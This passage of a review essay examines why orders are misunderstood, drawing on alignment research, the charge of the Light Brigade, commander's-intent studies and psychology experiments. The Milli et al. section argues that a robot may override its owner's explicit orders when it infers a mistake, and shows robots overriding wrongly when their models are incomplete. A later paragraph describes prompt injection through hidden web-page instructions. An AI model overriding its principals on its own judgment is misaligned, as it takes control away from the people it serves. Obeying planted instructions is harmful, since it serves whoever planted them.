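An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings can use only the two "yes" rows, and gives the bakery a 5 percent chance of being her favourite. An observer who uses all four rows gives it about 90 percent. This second estimate relies on the trip on which her ignorance didn't matter. If every trip had been of the other kind, the second observer would never have given the bakery more than about a one in three chance, however many trips there were, but would at least have stayed unsure. The first observer would have become more and more confident of the wrong answer.

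Rane and colleagues compared the two methods on small computer mazes, in which some simulated walkers noticed shortcuts through the obstacles and others didn't. The methods did about equally well for walkers who noticed the shortcuts. The other walkers' favourite goal usually lay behind a shortcut, and for them the usual method gave the wrong answer with high confidence, while the joint method gave the right one.

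They then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 percent answered correctly, but in the hard one only 70 percent did, even though the instructions had told them that walkers might overlook the shortcuts. So people do allow for what someone else hasn't noticed, though not always. Across the scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the usual one, though four scenarios is very few for a correlation.

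The paper also gives a formula for the most reward that can be lost by ignoring someone's picture of the world. This limit grows with the mismatch between the picture and reality, with the size of the rewards and, very steeply, with how far ahead the person looks. For large mismatches, the limit is too high to be informative. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step into the future counts for 90 percent of the one before, the formula allows a loss of up to 180, even though the total rewards of any two plans can differ by at most 20. The maze results are better evidence that the problem is real.

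The joint method worked because the researchers had specified which feature a walker might overlook. A household robot would have to guess what its owner had overlooked. Suppose the owner always carries the shopping round to the front door because he doesn't know that the side door is unlocked. The robot could attribute this to ignorance, a liking for the front hall or a neighbour's dog by the side door, but it would consider only the explanations included in its model.

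### Orders that outlive their world model

A machine's picture of the world can also change after it is given a goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power that is ordered to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

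Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. Every hypothesis the machine can consider is then a universe of indivisible atoms, in which carbon is type 6, and its goal is to maximise the number of type-6 atoms bonded to four others. When the machine observes the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built out of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. So it tries to make diamond in the world it believes lies outside this computer, and we can't predict what it would do to our world in the process.

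A sensible person would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. According to Arbital, nobody has a formula for this step, and it may involve choices about what matters. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original order doesn't settle whether it counts. The machine could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new picture of the world, and its old definition of "programmer" may also refer to carbon atoms.

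Arbital calls these set-ups unrealistic but predicts that the problem will arise long before any machine discovers new physics, as soon as one finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A household robot might have the same problem after a software update. Its owner might once have told it never to put the good glasses in the dishwasher, but the new software sorts tableware by material and shape and has no category that matches "the good glasses".

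de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of predicament an ontological crisis and tries out a way to resolve it. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's method searches for a translation from the new cells to the old ones, and another back again, such that each model can predict the other's movements and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

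The best of ten runs matched the ends of the longer corridor with the ends of the old one, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a score of 1 to the right-hand end of the longer corridor and 0 to every other cell, which is surely what the designer wanted.

That goal was easy to translate because the sensor marks the ends of the corridor in both models. If the order had been to stand in the third cell, the same translation would give the new fourth cell a full score and the new third cell about half, so the agent would go to the fourth. That would satisfy a commander who meant "next to the right-hand end" but not one who meant "third from the left". In a corridor of four cells, both descriptions refer to the same cell, so nobody would have thought to say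 which was meant. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, traces such cases to a common source in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense, like trees, cars and other people's happiness, and these are variables in a person's world model. Suppose a machine tries to learn what someone wants by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. One of these worlds has a genocide that doesn't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks it as high as a peaceful world. If mass graves do show up in some pictures, usually in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low, the machine may only learn to keep killings out of the news. The person wanted the killings not to happen, whether or not anyone saw evidence of them.

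The machine therefore needs to find whatever in the world corresponds to the variables in the person's model, and sometimes nothing does. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. A machine that adopts the person's model will make the person's mistakes, but a better model may not include the things the person cares about.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

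Wentworth also offers a reason for hope, the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* defines it as the claim that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself, that these simple summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. If this is right, a machine with a very different world model would still contain something that corresponds to "tree".

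*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one person's concepts are guaranteed to be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world and make identical predictions about them, but they may explain what they see with different concepts. Each person's concepts must account for everything that links the two parts. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's concepts is then guaranteed to be able to work out the value of Alice's, whatever concepts Bob uses, if and only if Alice's can be worked out from either part alone.

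The temperature of a gas passes the test. Once a gas has settled to an even temperature, two distant regions share only that temperature, and measuring either region reveals it. Any link between the two regions in Bob's model must go through Bob's concepts, so those concepts must contain the temperature, under whatever name.

The "only if" holds because Bob is free to use very odd concepts. He could use a complete record of the first region, which would account for everything that links it to the second, or he could use a complete record of the second. If Alice can be sure of finding a concept in either record, she must be able to work it out from either region alone.

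The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. For example, if someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times, the same side will nearly always come up more often in both batches, unless the coin is close to fair. So anyone who knows the bias can nearly always say which side that was.

Two cameras on opposite sides of a table can usually each tell that there is a glass on it. But neither the bank letters nor the rest of the table shows whether this family keeps its bank letters, so there is no such guarantee that "clutter" can be translated. A robot might still learn to use the word as the family does. Even though Alice and Bob agree on every prediction about what they observe, which is more agreement than Davidson required of two speakers, some of their concepts may have no translation.

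The theorem doesn't establish how many everyday concepts meet its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell say such concepts don't always exist, but they think minds largely converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already picked out most of the possible meanings. Neural networks contain structures people can interpret, and researchers have had some success merging parts of separate networks.

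A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that languages, cultures and even academic fields divide up the world differently, although human brains are nearly identical. That seems a good objection to the claim that all minds end up with the same concepts, but a weaker one to the claim that they have many in common. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes the literature for big gaps and too much hand-waving between the mathematics and the examples. The field is also tiny, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten people work on it full-time. The theorem is sound mathematics, but finding out whether it covers the words in a typical command requires measuring the concepts that people and machines actually have.

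### When a robot should override an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot that can misread its commander's goals should simply do as it is told. In the paper's model, the robot wants whatever the commander wants. The commander knows what that is, but the robot has to infer it from orders. Commanders make mistakes, but the worse a mistake would be, the less likely they are to make it.

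Suppose an owner chooses each day between a quiet cleaning programme and a fast, loud one. The owner prefers the quiet one but presses the wrong button one time in ten. The robot starts with no idea which programme the owner prefers, but it knows how often the owner presses the wrong button. After nine orders for quiet and one for loud, the odds that the owner prefers quiet are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. The next time the owner orders the loud programme, the robot should run the quiet one. This robot would soon run the right programme nearly every time, compared with 90 percent of the time for a robot that always obeyed.

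Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that draws the best possible inferences from its orders does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the commander never makes mistakes. The worse the commander's orders, the more the inferring robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

All of this assumes that the robot's model includes everything the commander cares about. Suppose that the owner never presses the wrong button, and orders the loud programme only when visitors are due within the hour, which happens one day in ten. The robot's model doesn't include visitors. It receives the same orders as before, so it reaches the same conclusion and runs the quiet programme. This time it is wrong whenever it overrides the owner, because the visitors arrive while it is still cleaning, whereas an obedient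 robot would have made no mistakes.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the commander. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. It is therefore much safer to give a robot too many features than too few. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow an order, but think they should err on the side of obedience until then.

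They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. For a trial period (ten orders in their simulations), the robot obeys every order. For each one, it checks whether any preferences its model allows would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail the check, the commander probably cares about something the model leaves out, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots that used this check did better when features were missing and no worse when the model was complete.

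The check can only detect orders that no preferences in the model could explain. It would detect no problem with the cleaning robot, because a liking for noise would explain any single order for the loud programme. After its trial period, the robot would start overriding its owner and continue until someone told it about the visitors.

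## Military orders: historical cases and field studies

Armies have sent written orders over distances for centuries, and when one goes badly wrong, the officers involved tend to argue about it on the record. The sender and receiver are both human and usually share a language, a profession and a rulebook. That is far more common ground than a commander has with a robot, so their failures give a rough baseline for what to expect of one.

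### Which guns?

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, a Russian force attacked the British supply port of Balaklava. It overran several small forts on the Causeway Heights, a low line of hills dividing the plain into a north and a south valley, and captured the British naval guns inside them. Lord Raglan, the British commander, watched from a ridge about six hundred feet above the plain, while Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, was on the plain below.

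At about 10.40 one of Raglan's staff saw the Russians bringing up horses and tackle, apparently to drag the captured guns away. Raglan dictated an order, reproduced in the National Army Museum's *Battle of Balaklava*, for the cavalry to move quickly "to the front", go after the enemy and try to stop them "carrying away the guns". Horse artillery could go too, French cavalry was on the left, and the matter was "immediate". Everyone on the ridge knew which front, enemy and guns the order meant because they could see them.

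Lucan described what happened next in a speech to the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*. He read the order carefully, objected that such an attack would be useless and dangerous, and asked where he was to go and what he was to do, since he could see neither enemy nor guns. Captain Louis Nolan, the aide who had brought the order, pointed and replied, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns!" Lucan thought he was pointing at the far end of the north valley, where a Russian battery stood, and sent the Light Brigade to attack it. About 676 men rode into fire from three sides. The brigade lost 107 dead, 187 wounded and 50 missing.

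The military historian Saul David describes visiting both viewpoints in *The Charge of the Light Brigade*. From Raglan's ridge, the Causeway Heights look like a slight rise in the ground. From the knoll where Lucan probably received the order, rising ground hides the forts. David concludes that Raglan wanted the cavalry to move along a gentle slope and hurry the Russians into leaving the guns behind. But Hibbert (1961) points out in *The Destruction of Lord Raglan* that the only guns Lucan could see were at the end of the valley. As with the wine glass behind the fruit bowl, both men knew what a gun was, but they could see different things, so they took "the guns" to mean different guns.

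The word "heights" could have made the order Nolan carried clear. Raglan had used it in an order at ten o'clock, which told the cavalry to advance and take any opportunity to recover the heights. In a letter that Hansard prints, Raglan explained that he had meant the later order to repeat the earlier one. Lucan insisted that nobody had ever given him reason to connect the two. Between the orders, he had waited for infantry because he thought it was supposed to support him before he moved, while Raglan thought he was ignoring the first order.

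They could not even agree afterwards on what the ten o'clock order had said. In the original, according to Lucan, there was a full stop after the statement that infantry "have been ordered", and then a new sentence, "Advance on two fronts", which applied to the cavalry. In Raglan's copy the stop had disappeared, so it was the infantry that would advance on two fronts. (Lucan conceded that the slip might have been in a copy he had made himself.)

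Lucan noticed that something was missing and asked about it, unlike the production associate who sent Gary's slides to Vienna without the handouts. Nolan answered with a gesture and the word "there", which didn't help because they work only if both people can see what is meant. Lucan could have asked again, but he pointed out that the Queen's Regulations required officers to obey an order brought by an aide as readily as if the general had delivered it in person. Nolan had also said that the cavalry should "attack immediately", though Raglan later observed that the word "attack" was not in the written note. That evening Raglan told Lucan that a lieutenant-general should have used his discretion.

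Much of this comes from two men defending their reputations, and a shell killed Nolan before he could give his version. What David saw on the ground is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. History Today's *Why the Light Brigade Charged* offers a rival explanation, that Lucan and his deputy, Lord Cardigan, knew the order was mad but gave in to their men, who were dying of cholera and tired of being called cowards. The infantry general George Cathcart refused an order that day and nobody reprimanded him, so fear of punishment can't fully explain the charge. Pressure from the men may well be why Lucan did not refuse, but it explains less well why he had the wrong guns in mind. To account for that, the article supposes that Raglan did order an attack on the valley battery, which Raglan denied in his own letter.

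The case shows that two experienced officers with the same language and training can read a short order in incompatible ways because they are standing in different places. It can't show how often this happens, because people remember this order for how it ended and rarely remember orders that were carried out as intended. Raglan sent Lucan four orders that morning, and neither man's account records any disagreement about what the first two meant.

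### Thirty-two decisions

A count requires a sample of orders chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, collected such a sample in a study he published in 2000. He studied commander's intent, which rests on the idea that a subordinate who knows the purpose of an operation can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. The concept entered the US Army's main operations manual in 1982. Under American doctrine, the statement of the commander's intent should be concise enough for officers two levels down to understand.

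Four active battalions took part: two tank, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders, which they explained back to the battalion commander.

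Shattuck's team next wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something had kept the companies from completing their task, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's goal. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do. The company commanders said what they would do, without having heard those expectations. Sixteen company commanders responded to two reports each, which gave the team 32 decisions to compare.

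The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32, or 53 percent, matched their intent. Shattuck thought this too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had reached the expected decision only by misreading the situation. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 matches remained, or 34 percent.

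The officers who matched usually began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. Those who didn't match generally left the statement out of their reasoning. One wanted to reposition his company when there was no time, so the enemy would have hit it from the side as it moved. A few waited for more information before acting. Others did not use information they had about the enemy, or stuck to their assigned task although events nearby had put the whole operation at risk.

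Some pairs of officers also disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay", although they had learned them from the same institution. Like Wittgenstein's pupil and teacher, they could have gone years without discovering the disagreement.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had worked for them longer did not clearly do better. With only sixteen officers, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The main percentages are also imprecise. Even if the 32 decisions had been independent, 17 matches would be compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 69 percent, and the decisions weren't independent, because each battalion commander judged eight of them.

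Shattuck also made the situations hard on purpose, to test what happens after a plan breaks down, so his figures do not measure how often ordinary orders fail. They are more relevant to a robot that runs out of shelf space than to one with an empty sideboard in front of it. Still, all of these officers had explained their plans to the commander beforehand. That would have shown him whether they understood the plan, but evidently not what they would do if it broke down.

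### A particular answer or a range of answers

In *Mission Command*, the Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart (2009) raises a serious objection to the scoring. By his reading of the study, the battalion commanders compared each response with the action they had expected, when they should have asked whether it fell within the bounds of their intent. Suppose someone tells a robot to clear the table so that guests can sit down, and expects it to put the plates on the sideboard. If the robot puts them in the dishwasher, it has still done what the order was meant to achieve.

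On this view, the three decisions that were "along the right lines" may have been good, and Stewart wants to know how many of the 15 rejected ones were too. Removing only the three lucky matches leaves 14 of 32, or 44 percent, as a minimum, and the data don't show how much higher the true figure would be. But the criticism doesn't justify the decisions of officers who misread the situation or meant something else by "delay".

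Stewart connects the scoring to a difference between armies. Some commanders use intent to lead subordinates to a particular solution, while others use it to set limits within which any solution is acceptable. He suspects that the US Army leans towards the first approach and the British Army towards the second. In 35 American intent statements that the psychologist Gary Klein analysed, more than a third of the content was about the plan, and only eight statements mentioned the mission's higher-level purpose. Australian and British officers ranked purpose third and fourth among the things such a statement should contain. When another researcher asked 30 British and 30 American officers what mattered most to them, over 80 percent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose intent and roughly 30 percent chose the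 task.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, as Stewart admits. Klein studied what American commanders wrote, whereas the Australian and British researchers asked officers for their opinions, and people don't always write the kind of orders they say they favor.

*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that bears on which kind of statement works better. Participants in a simulated law-enforcement task ranked possible courses of action, and the researchers measured how closely a subordinate's ranking matched the commander's. Such a measure gives partial credit, which avoids the all-or-nothing judgement Stewart complained of. If there are four options and the subordinate swaps only the commander's top two, the usual formula for rank correlation gives 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

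Some statements of intent prescribed specific actions, while others gave the values by which to choose among actions, such as how much weight to put on risk and cost. When missions changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced more agreement. Similarly, someone told only to put the plates on the sideboard has no guidance once it is full, but someone told that eight people must be able to sit down and nothing should get broken still knows not to put the plates on the chairs. The result concerns agreement about preferences in a simulation, which differs considerably from carrying out an order under pressure, but it is consistent with Shattuck's finding that successful officers went back to the statement of intent.

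In *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Holder (2017) suggests that openly stated priorities could guide a robot's choices and let its operator predict them. Soldiers he spoke to found such priorities easy to relate to, for example whether to keep contact with the enemy or rescue a comrade when the rescue would endanger others. But he concludes that an intent statement is not enough for people or robots without background knowledge.

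### How armies compensate

Military organisations have had good reason to distrust the assumption that subordinates share their commander's understanding of a situation, and they have developed habits that do not depend on it. Each habit deals with some misunderstandings but not others.

The five-paragraph order has fixed headings: situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. The headings make the sender write down things that would otherwise seem too obvious to mention. An order to Lucan in this form would have begun with the situation, and would probably have named the Causeway Heights, where the Russians were removing British guns from the forts. But a format can't make the sender think of everything, and even the full written orders, maps and overlays given to Shattuck's officers left things out.

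Armies also restrict vocabulary by using phonetic alphabets, call signs, and short code words with agreed meanings. This works better for letters and numbers, which people can learn perfectly, than for a word like "delay", where officers who have all read the definition can still have different ideas of what counts.

In readback, the receiver repeats the message, which a robot can do by confirming orders aloud. Readback catches words that someone misheard or left out, but Lucan could have read back every word of his order correctly and still charged the wrong battery. A back brief, in which the receiver explains in his own words what he is going to do, would have served him better. "I am to attack the battery at the end of the north valley" would have exposed the mistake to anyone who knew what Raglan wanted. But someone who knows the intention has to hear the back brief and have time to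 correct it. Raglan was up on the ridge, and the brigade was moving within about half an hour of the order.

The most drastic remedy is a battle management language, a formal language for orders and reports in which every expression has one meaning, so that both people and software can process it. Its designers want it especially for coalitions, whose members have different languages and military cultures. It would require an identifier or a position for "the guns", and the Light Brigade would have had the right target. But the sender has to know which details to supply. Raglan did not realise that the position of the guns was in doubt, and a form that required it would have helped him only because the form's designers had thought of positions in advance. They could not have provided for a household's bank letters unless they knew that the household kept them.

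How much a commander needs to spell out depends on how much the two sides already share. Stewart describes the theory of the Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who compare intent to an iceberg. The commander states the part above the water, and the much larger part below consists of personal, military and cultural expectations. A general with long experience of multinational forces told British researchers that commanding people by intent when they don't really understand the approach is likely to produce chaos, which pushes coalitions towards "command by detailed orders". A robot new to a household is more like a coalition partner than an old comrade, so by the general's reasoning it should start with detailed orders.

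Detailed orders have the opposite weakness: they fail when circumstances change. The Prussian army expected its officers to handle such changes. Stewart repeats a story about Prince Frederick Charles, who heard a major excuse a tactical error by saying he was following an order. The prince replied that the king had made him a major because he believed he would know when not to obey. To know that, an officer must be able to tell a bad order from one he has misunderstood. Being confident about which it is can make things worse, as Milli and colleagues showed for robots with incomplete models.

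### Freestone's case against ordinary language

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army's research centre with sources up to July 2025, Jamie Freestone concludes from this history that everyday language is the wrong medium for commanding machines and always will be. It evolved among people who partly cooperated and partly competed, so it is full of ambiguity, some of it useful to speakers who want to mislead. It also leaves a great deal to context. In a programming language, by contrast, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer has to state everything the computer needs.

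An AI agent turns an order in ordinary language into program code, requests to other software or clicks on a screen, and may lose the commander's intent in the process. Freestone's example is an order to book a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The agent must decide which Wednesday is meant and how far from seven is acceptable. Armies have long worked to reduce such problems between people but have not eliminated them. Freestone therefore expects models to improve but ordinary language to remain imprecise, and advises the Australian Army to limit systems that take orders in ordinary language to low-stakes office work. Freestone also advises the Army not to let agents operate a user's computer, talk to one another or issue orders, and to keep humans in charge of its code.

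Part of this is already out of date. Freestone thought that agents were nowhere near reliable enough to operate a person's computer on their behalf, and called ordinary language the crucial bottleneck in their development. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. People direct much of this work in ordinary language, which is as ambiguous as it was in 2025, so its ambiguity alone can't have made the earlier agents unreliable.

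The Light Brigade shows where the argument goes wrong. Put Lucan on the ridge beside Raglan and hand him the same piece of paper, and he would very probably have understood it. The words would be no less ambiguous, but he would have had the context to settle them. Whether an order gets through depends on the order and the receiver together, and a receiver can improve even if the language never does. Freestone half accepts this in observing that context resolves ambiguity, and in suggesting that a model able to go on learning from its user would misunderstand less. (Shattuck's officers, who gained nothing visible from up to 21 months together, are a reason not to expect too much of that.)

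Programming languages don't get rid of the problem either, because people can misunderstand each other before any code is written. Somebody has to decide what the program should do, and usually learns this from other people in ordinary language. If a client asks for a list of "active customers" and the programmer guesses wrongly what "active" means, the computer will execute an unambiguous program and print the wrong list.

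Freestone's argument holds better for orders that leave out facts about the speaker's situation than for orders that leave out general knowledge. In one of its examples, borrowed from the psychologist Steven Pinker, Ralph is an elephant and elephants have tusks. People know without being told that Ralph has his own tusks and doesn't share a set with the other elephants. This is general knowledge, and current models have it. Pinker's list also includes words like "here", "that" and "now", which depend on the speaker's situation. A model trained on everything ever written about artillery could still not identify which guns Raglan was looking at. Software tasks suit agents partly because much of the relevant situation is in files that the agent can open, and because a program can often be tested before anyone relies on it, whereas Lucan could not test his reading of Raglan's order before acting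 on it.

Freestone's worry about prompt injection also still applies, since it has little to do with ambiguity. A language model receives both its orders and the material it reads as text, so it may carry out an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page or document. However well it understands the instruction, it still has to work out whether its commander gave it. Lucan faced a similar problem when Nolan added the word "attack" to an order that did not contain it, and army regulations required him to treat the aide's words as the general's.

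Freestone adds that people are trustworthy partly because others can punish them, whereas nobody can court-martial an agent. That is true, but the threat of punishment did not make Lucan more careful about what the order meant. By his own account, an officer who disobeyed an aide would have risked his commission, which gave Lucan a reason to stop asking questions and charge. An agent with no career to protect might more readily ask "which guns?" a second time, if its designers had given it a way to reach someone on the ridge.

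## Laboratory experiments on how well people share meanings

"Delay" is a technical term, so it is not very surprising that army officers disagree about it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for similar disagreement about words everyone knows. They recruited 1,799 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

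Half of the participants answered questions about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant had one target, such as "finch", and compared it with every pair of the nine other animals or politicians on the list, for a total of 36 questions. Each question appeared twice to show how consistent people were. Each time, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

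People repeated their own answers 88 percent of the time, but according to the paper, two people picked at random agreed only about 50 percent of the time. Carelessness alone can't explain this gap, because if everyone had the same concept of a finch and just answered a little carelessly, two people would agree about as often as one person gives the same answer twice.

### How many kinds of finch?

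To count the concepts, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts people into groups whose members answer alike. The model assumes that two members of a group will disagree on 12 percent of questions, because that is how often people disagreed with themselves. It adds a group only if doing so predicts the answers considerably better, so someone who answers a few questions oddly stays in the main group. But if twenty people all differ from everyone else on the same dozen questions, the model will put them in a group of their own.

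The model sorted about 90 people per word into between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. A larger sample would presumably contain more groups, so the researchers estimated how many they had missed with a formula that ecologists use for unseen species. The basic version squares the number of groups with exactly one member and divides by twice the number with exactly two. If a sample had nine groups, four with one member and two with two, the formula would add 16/4 = 4 unseen groups, for a total of 13. Using a refined version, Marti and colleagues conclude that at least ten to thirty variants of meaning exist even for common nouns.

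The estimate of unseen groups depends heavily on the one-person groups, and a participant who clicked at random could easily end up in one. People may also have remembered their first answers when a question came up again, which would make them look more consistent than they are and lead the model to find too many groups. The exact number of finch concepts is therefore doubtful. That there is more than one is much better supported, because a second experiment with a different method gave similar numbers. In it, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?", and the model found 6 to 11 groups for each animal. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. (As the researchers point out, some of them may have been disagreeing about "graceful" rather than about seals.)

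The 50 percent figure also needs correcting, or at least reinterpreting. When a question has only two answers, two people picked at random should agree at least about half the time. If 60 percent choose the penguin and 40 percent the whale, the chance that two people match is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, and an even split gives 50 percent. An average of 50 percent would require an even split on practically every question, yet on some questions more than 80 percent of people gave the same answer. The paper's figures for individual words go as low as 33 percent, which is impossible for simple agreement. These figures are probably correlations or something similar. If answers are evenly balanced overall, a correlation of 0.5 means that two people agree about 75 percent of the time. That is still below 88 percent, so the main finding holds, but the gap would be 13 percentage points instead of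 38.

More worryingly, people expected about two thirds of others to give the same answer as they did, almost regardless of how many really did. Someone whose answer only 10 percent of people shared would typically guess about 67 percent, an overestimate of 57 points. Someone in a 75 percent majority would guess slightly too low. The guesses rose reliably only when more than about 80 percent of people agreed. So people could recognise when nearly everyone agreed, but those in a small minority usually thought they were in the majority. A commander has to make this same judgement when deciding whether a word needs explaining.

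Most orders about finches could still succeed despite these differences, because two people who disagree about the whale and the penguin will still point to the same bird. The linguist William Labov's 1973 study of household containers is closer to what a robot has to do. He varied the containers' width, depth and contents, and found that people drew the line between cups and bowls in different places. They disagreed more about unusual containers than about typical ones. A robot told to fetch a cup will therefore probably do well with a typical cup and less well with a wide one that has no handle.

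People also disagree about words for actions. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) describes earlier attempts to let people control computers with verbs. Agreement on which word to use for a given function ranged from 7 to 18 percent, so most users would not have thought of the name that seemed obvious to a designer. Agreement on what a given word should do was about 15 percent.

Context narrows the possibilities. Kabbach and Herbelot describe an experiment in which people read that someone wanted a hotel to look like a tropical resort and had planted rows of something along the driveway. When offered palms, pines and a plant of a different kind, most people choose palms. People chose the expected word 74 percent of the time on average across all such passages, but the rate for individual passages ranged from 17 to 100 percent.

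### Tapped songs and sarcastic e-mails

People can also misjudge how much of their message gets through, even when both sides would define every word the same way. Newton (1990), in *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, a Stanford dissertation, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs. The listeners named three out of 120, or 2.5 percent.

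The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, but the listeners heard only knocking. People who know something find it hard to imagine what it is like not to know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Similarly, a commander who tells a robot to clear the table has in mind a picture of the table laid for eight that the command doesn't convey.

Tapping is an extreme case because it removes nearly everything that makes a song recognisable. E-mail removes much less from speech. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) had students send each other sarcastic or serious statements, some by e-mail and some as voice recordings. The senders expected the other person to recognise the tone nearly 80 percent of the time either way. Listeners recognised it about three quarters of the time, close to what the senders expected, but e-mail readers recognised it only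 56 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. The e-mail readers thought they had got about 90 percent right.

Kruger and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one for the tapping. Someone who writes a sarcastic sentence "hears" the sarcasm in it and has trouble seeing that a reader may not. The senders' estimates would have been about right for a voice recording, but the senders barely adjusted them for the fact that readers couldn't hear a voice.

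The curse of knowledge seems to be stronger in some tasks than in others. In a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, participants read about Vicki, who leaves her violin in a blue container. While she is out, someone moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container. Those who knew the violin was in the red container thought she was more likely to look there than did those who didn't know where it was, although Vicki had no way of knowing it was there. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* repeated the experiment and found a considerably smaller effect. People seem to be fairly good at predicting where Vicki will look, and much worse at judging whether a listener will recognize a song they tap.

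### The candle the speaker cannot see

People might understand each other better if they knew exactly what the other person could see. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) put sixteen open compartments between a speaker and a listener and blocked the speaker's view of a few of them. The speaker, who was secretly working for the researchers, told the listener which objects to move. In one arrangement the listener could see three candles, but the speaker couldn't see the smallest. When the speaker asked for "the small candle", that had to mean the smaller of the other two.

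The twenty listeners knew which compartments the speaker couldn't see into, but they still reached for the hidden object in 23 percent of trials. They corrected themselves in 6 percent and moved the object in the other 17 percent. Nobody reached for the hidden object when it didn't fit the instruction, such as a toy monkey. The researchers repeated the experiment with forty new listeners, who put the objects into the blocked compartments themselves, and these listeners reached for the hidden object in 20 percent of trials.

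A camera tracked the listeners' eyes, which on average went to the object hidden from the speaker before the right one. A tempting hidden object typically delayed the final choice by about 0.7 seconds. Keysar's listeners sometimes made the same kind of mistake as Lucan, who took "the guns" to be the guns he could see. But Lucan could not know what was visible from Raglan's ridge, whereas the listeners knew what the speaker could see.

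These percentages come from trials designed to cause mistakes. The hidden candle was the smallest one, so it fitted the words better than the candle the speaker meant. In ordinary conversation the listener's own view is usually a good guide, and a speaker can correct a mistake, so it may make sense to save the effort of thinking about what the other person sees. The listeners still took some account of the speaker's view. In the second experiment, they looked more at the shared objects than at the hidden ones during the five seconds before the important instruction.

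Other researchers have found that listeners can use the speaker's view almost at once. Tanenhaus, in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, calls the evidence for self-centred listening "striking", but an experiment he ran with Daphna Heller and Daniel Grodner in 2008 points the other way. Suppose a listener sees a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. On hearing "the big", the listener has to wait for the next word. But if the small box is hidden from the speaker, the speaker sees only one box and has no need to call it big. Listeners in this situation started looking at the big duck before they could have recognised the word "duck", so they had already worked out what the speaker could see and what that implied about the word "big".

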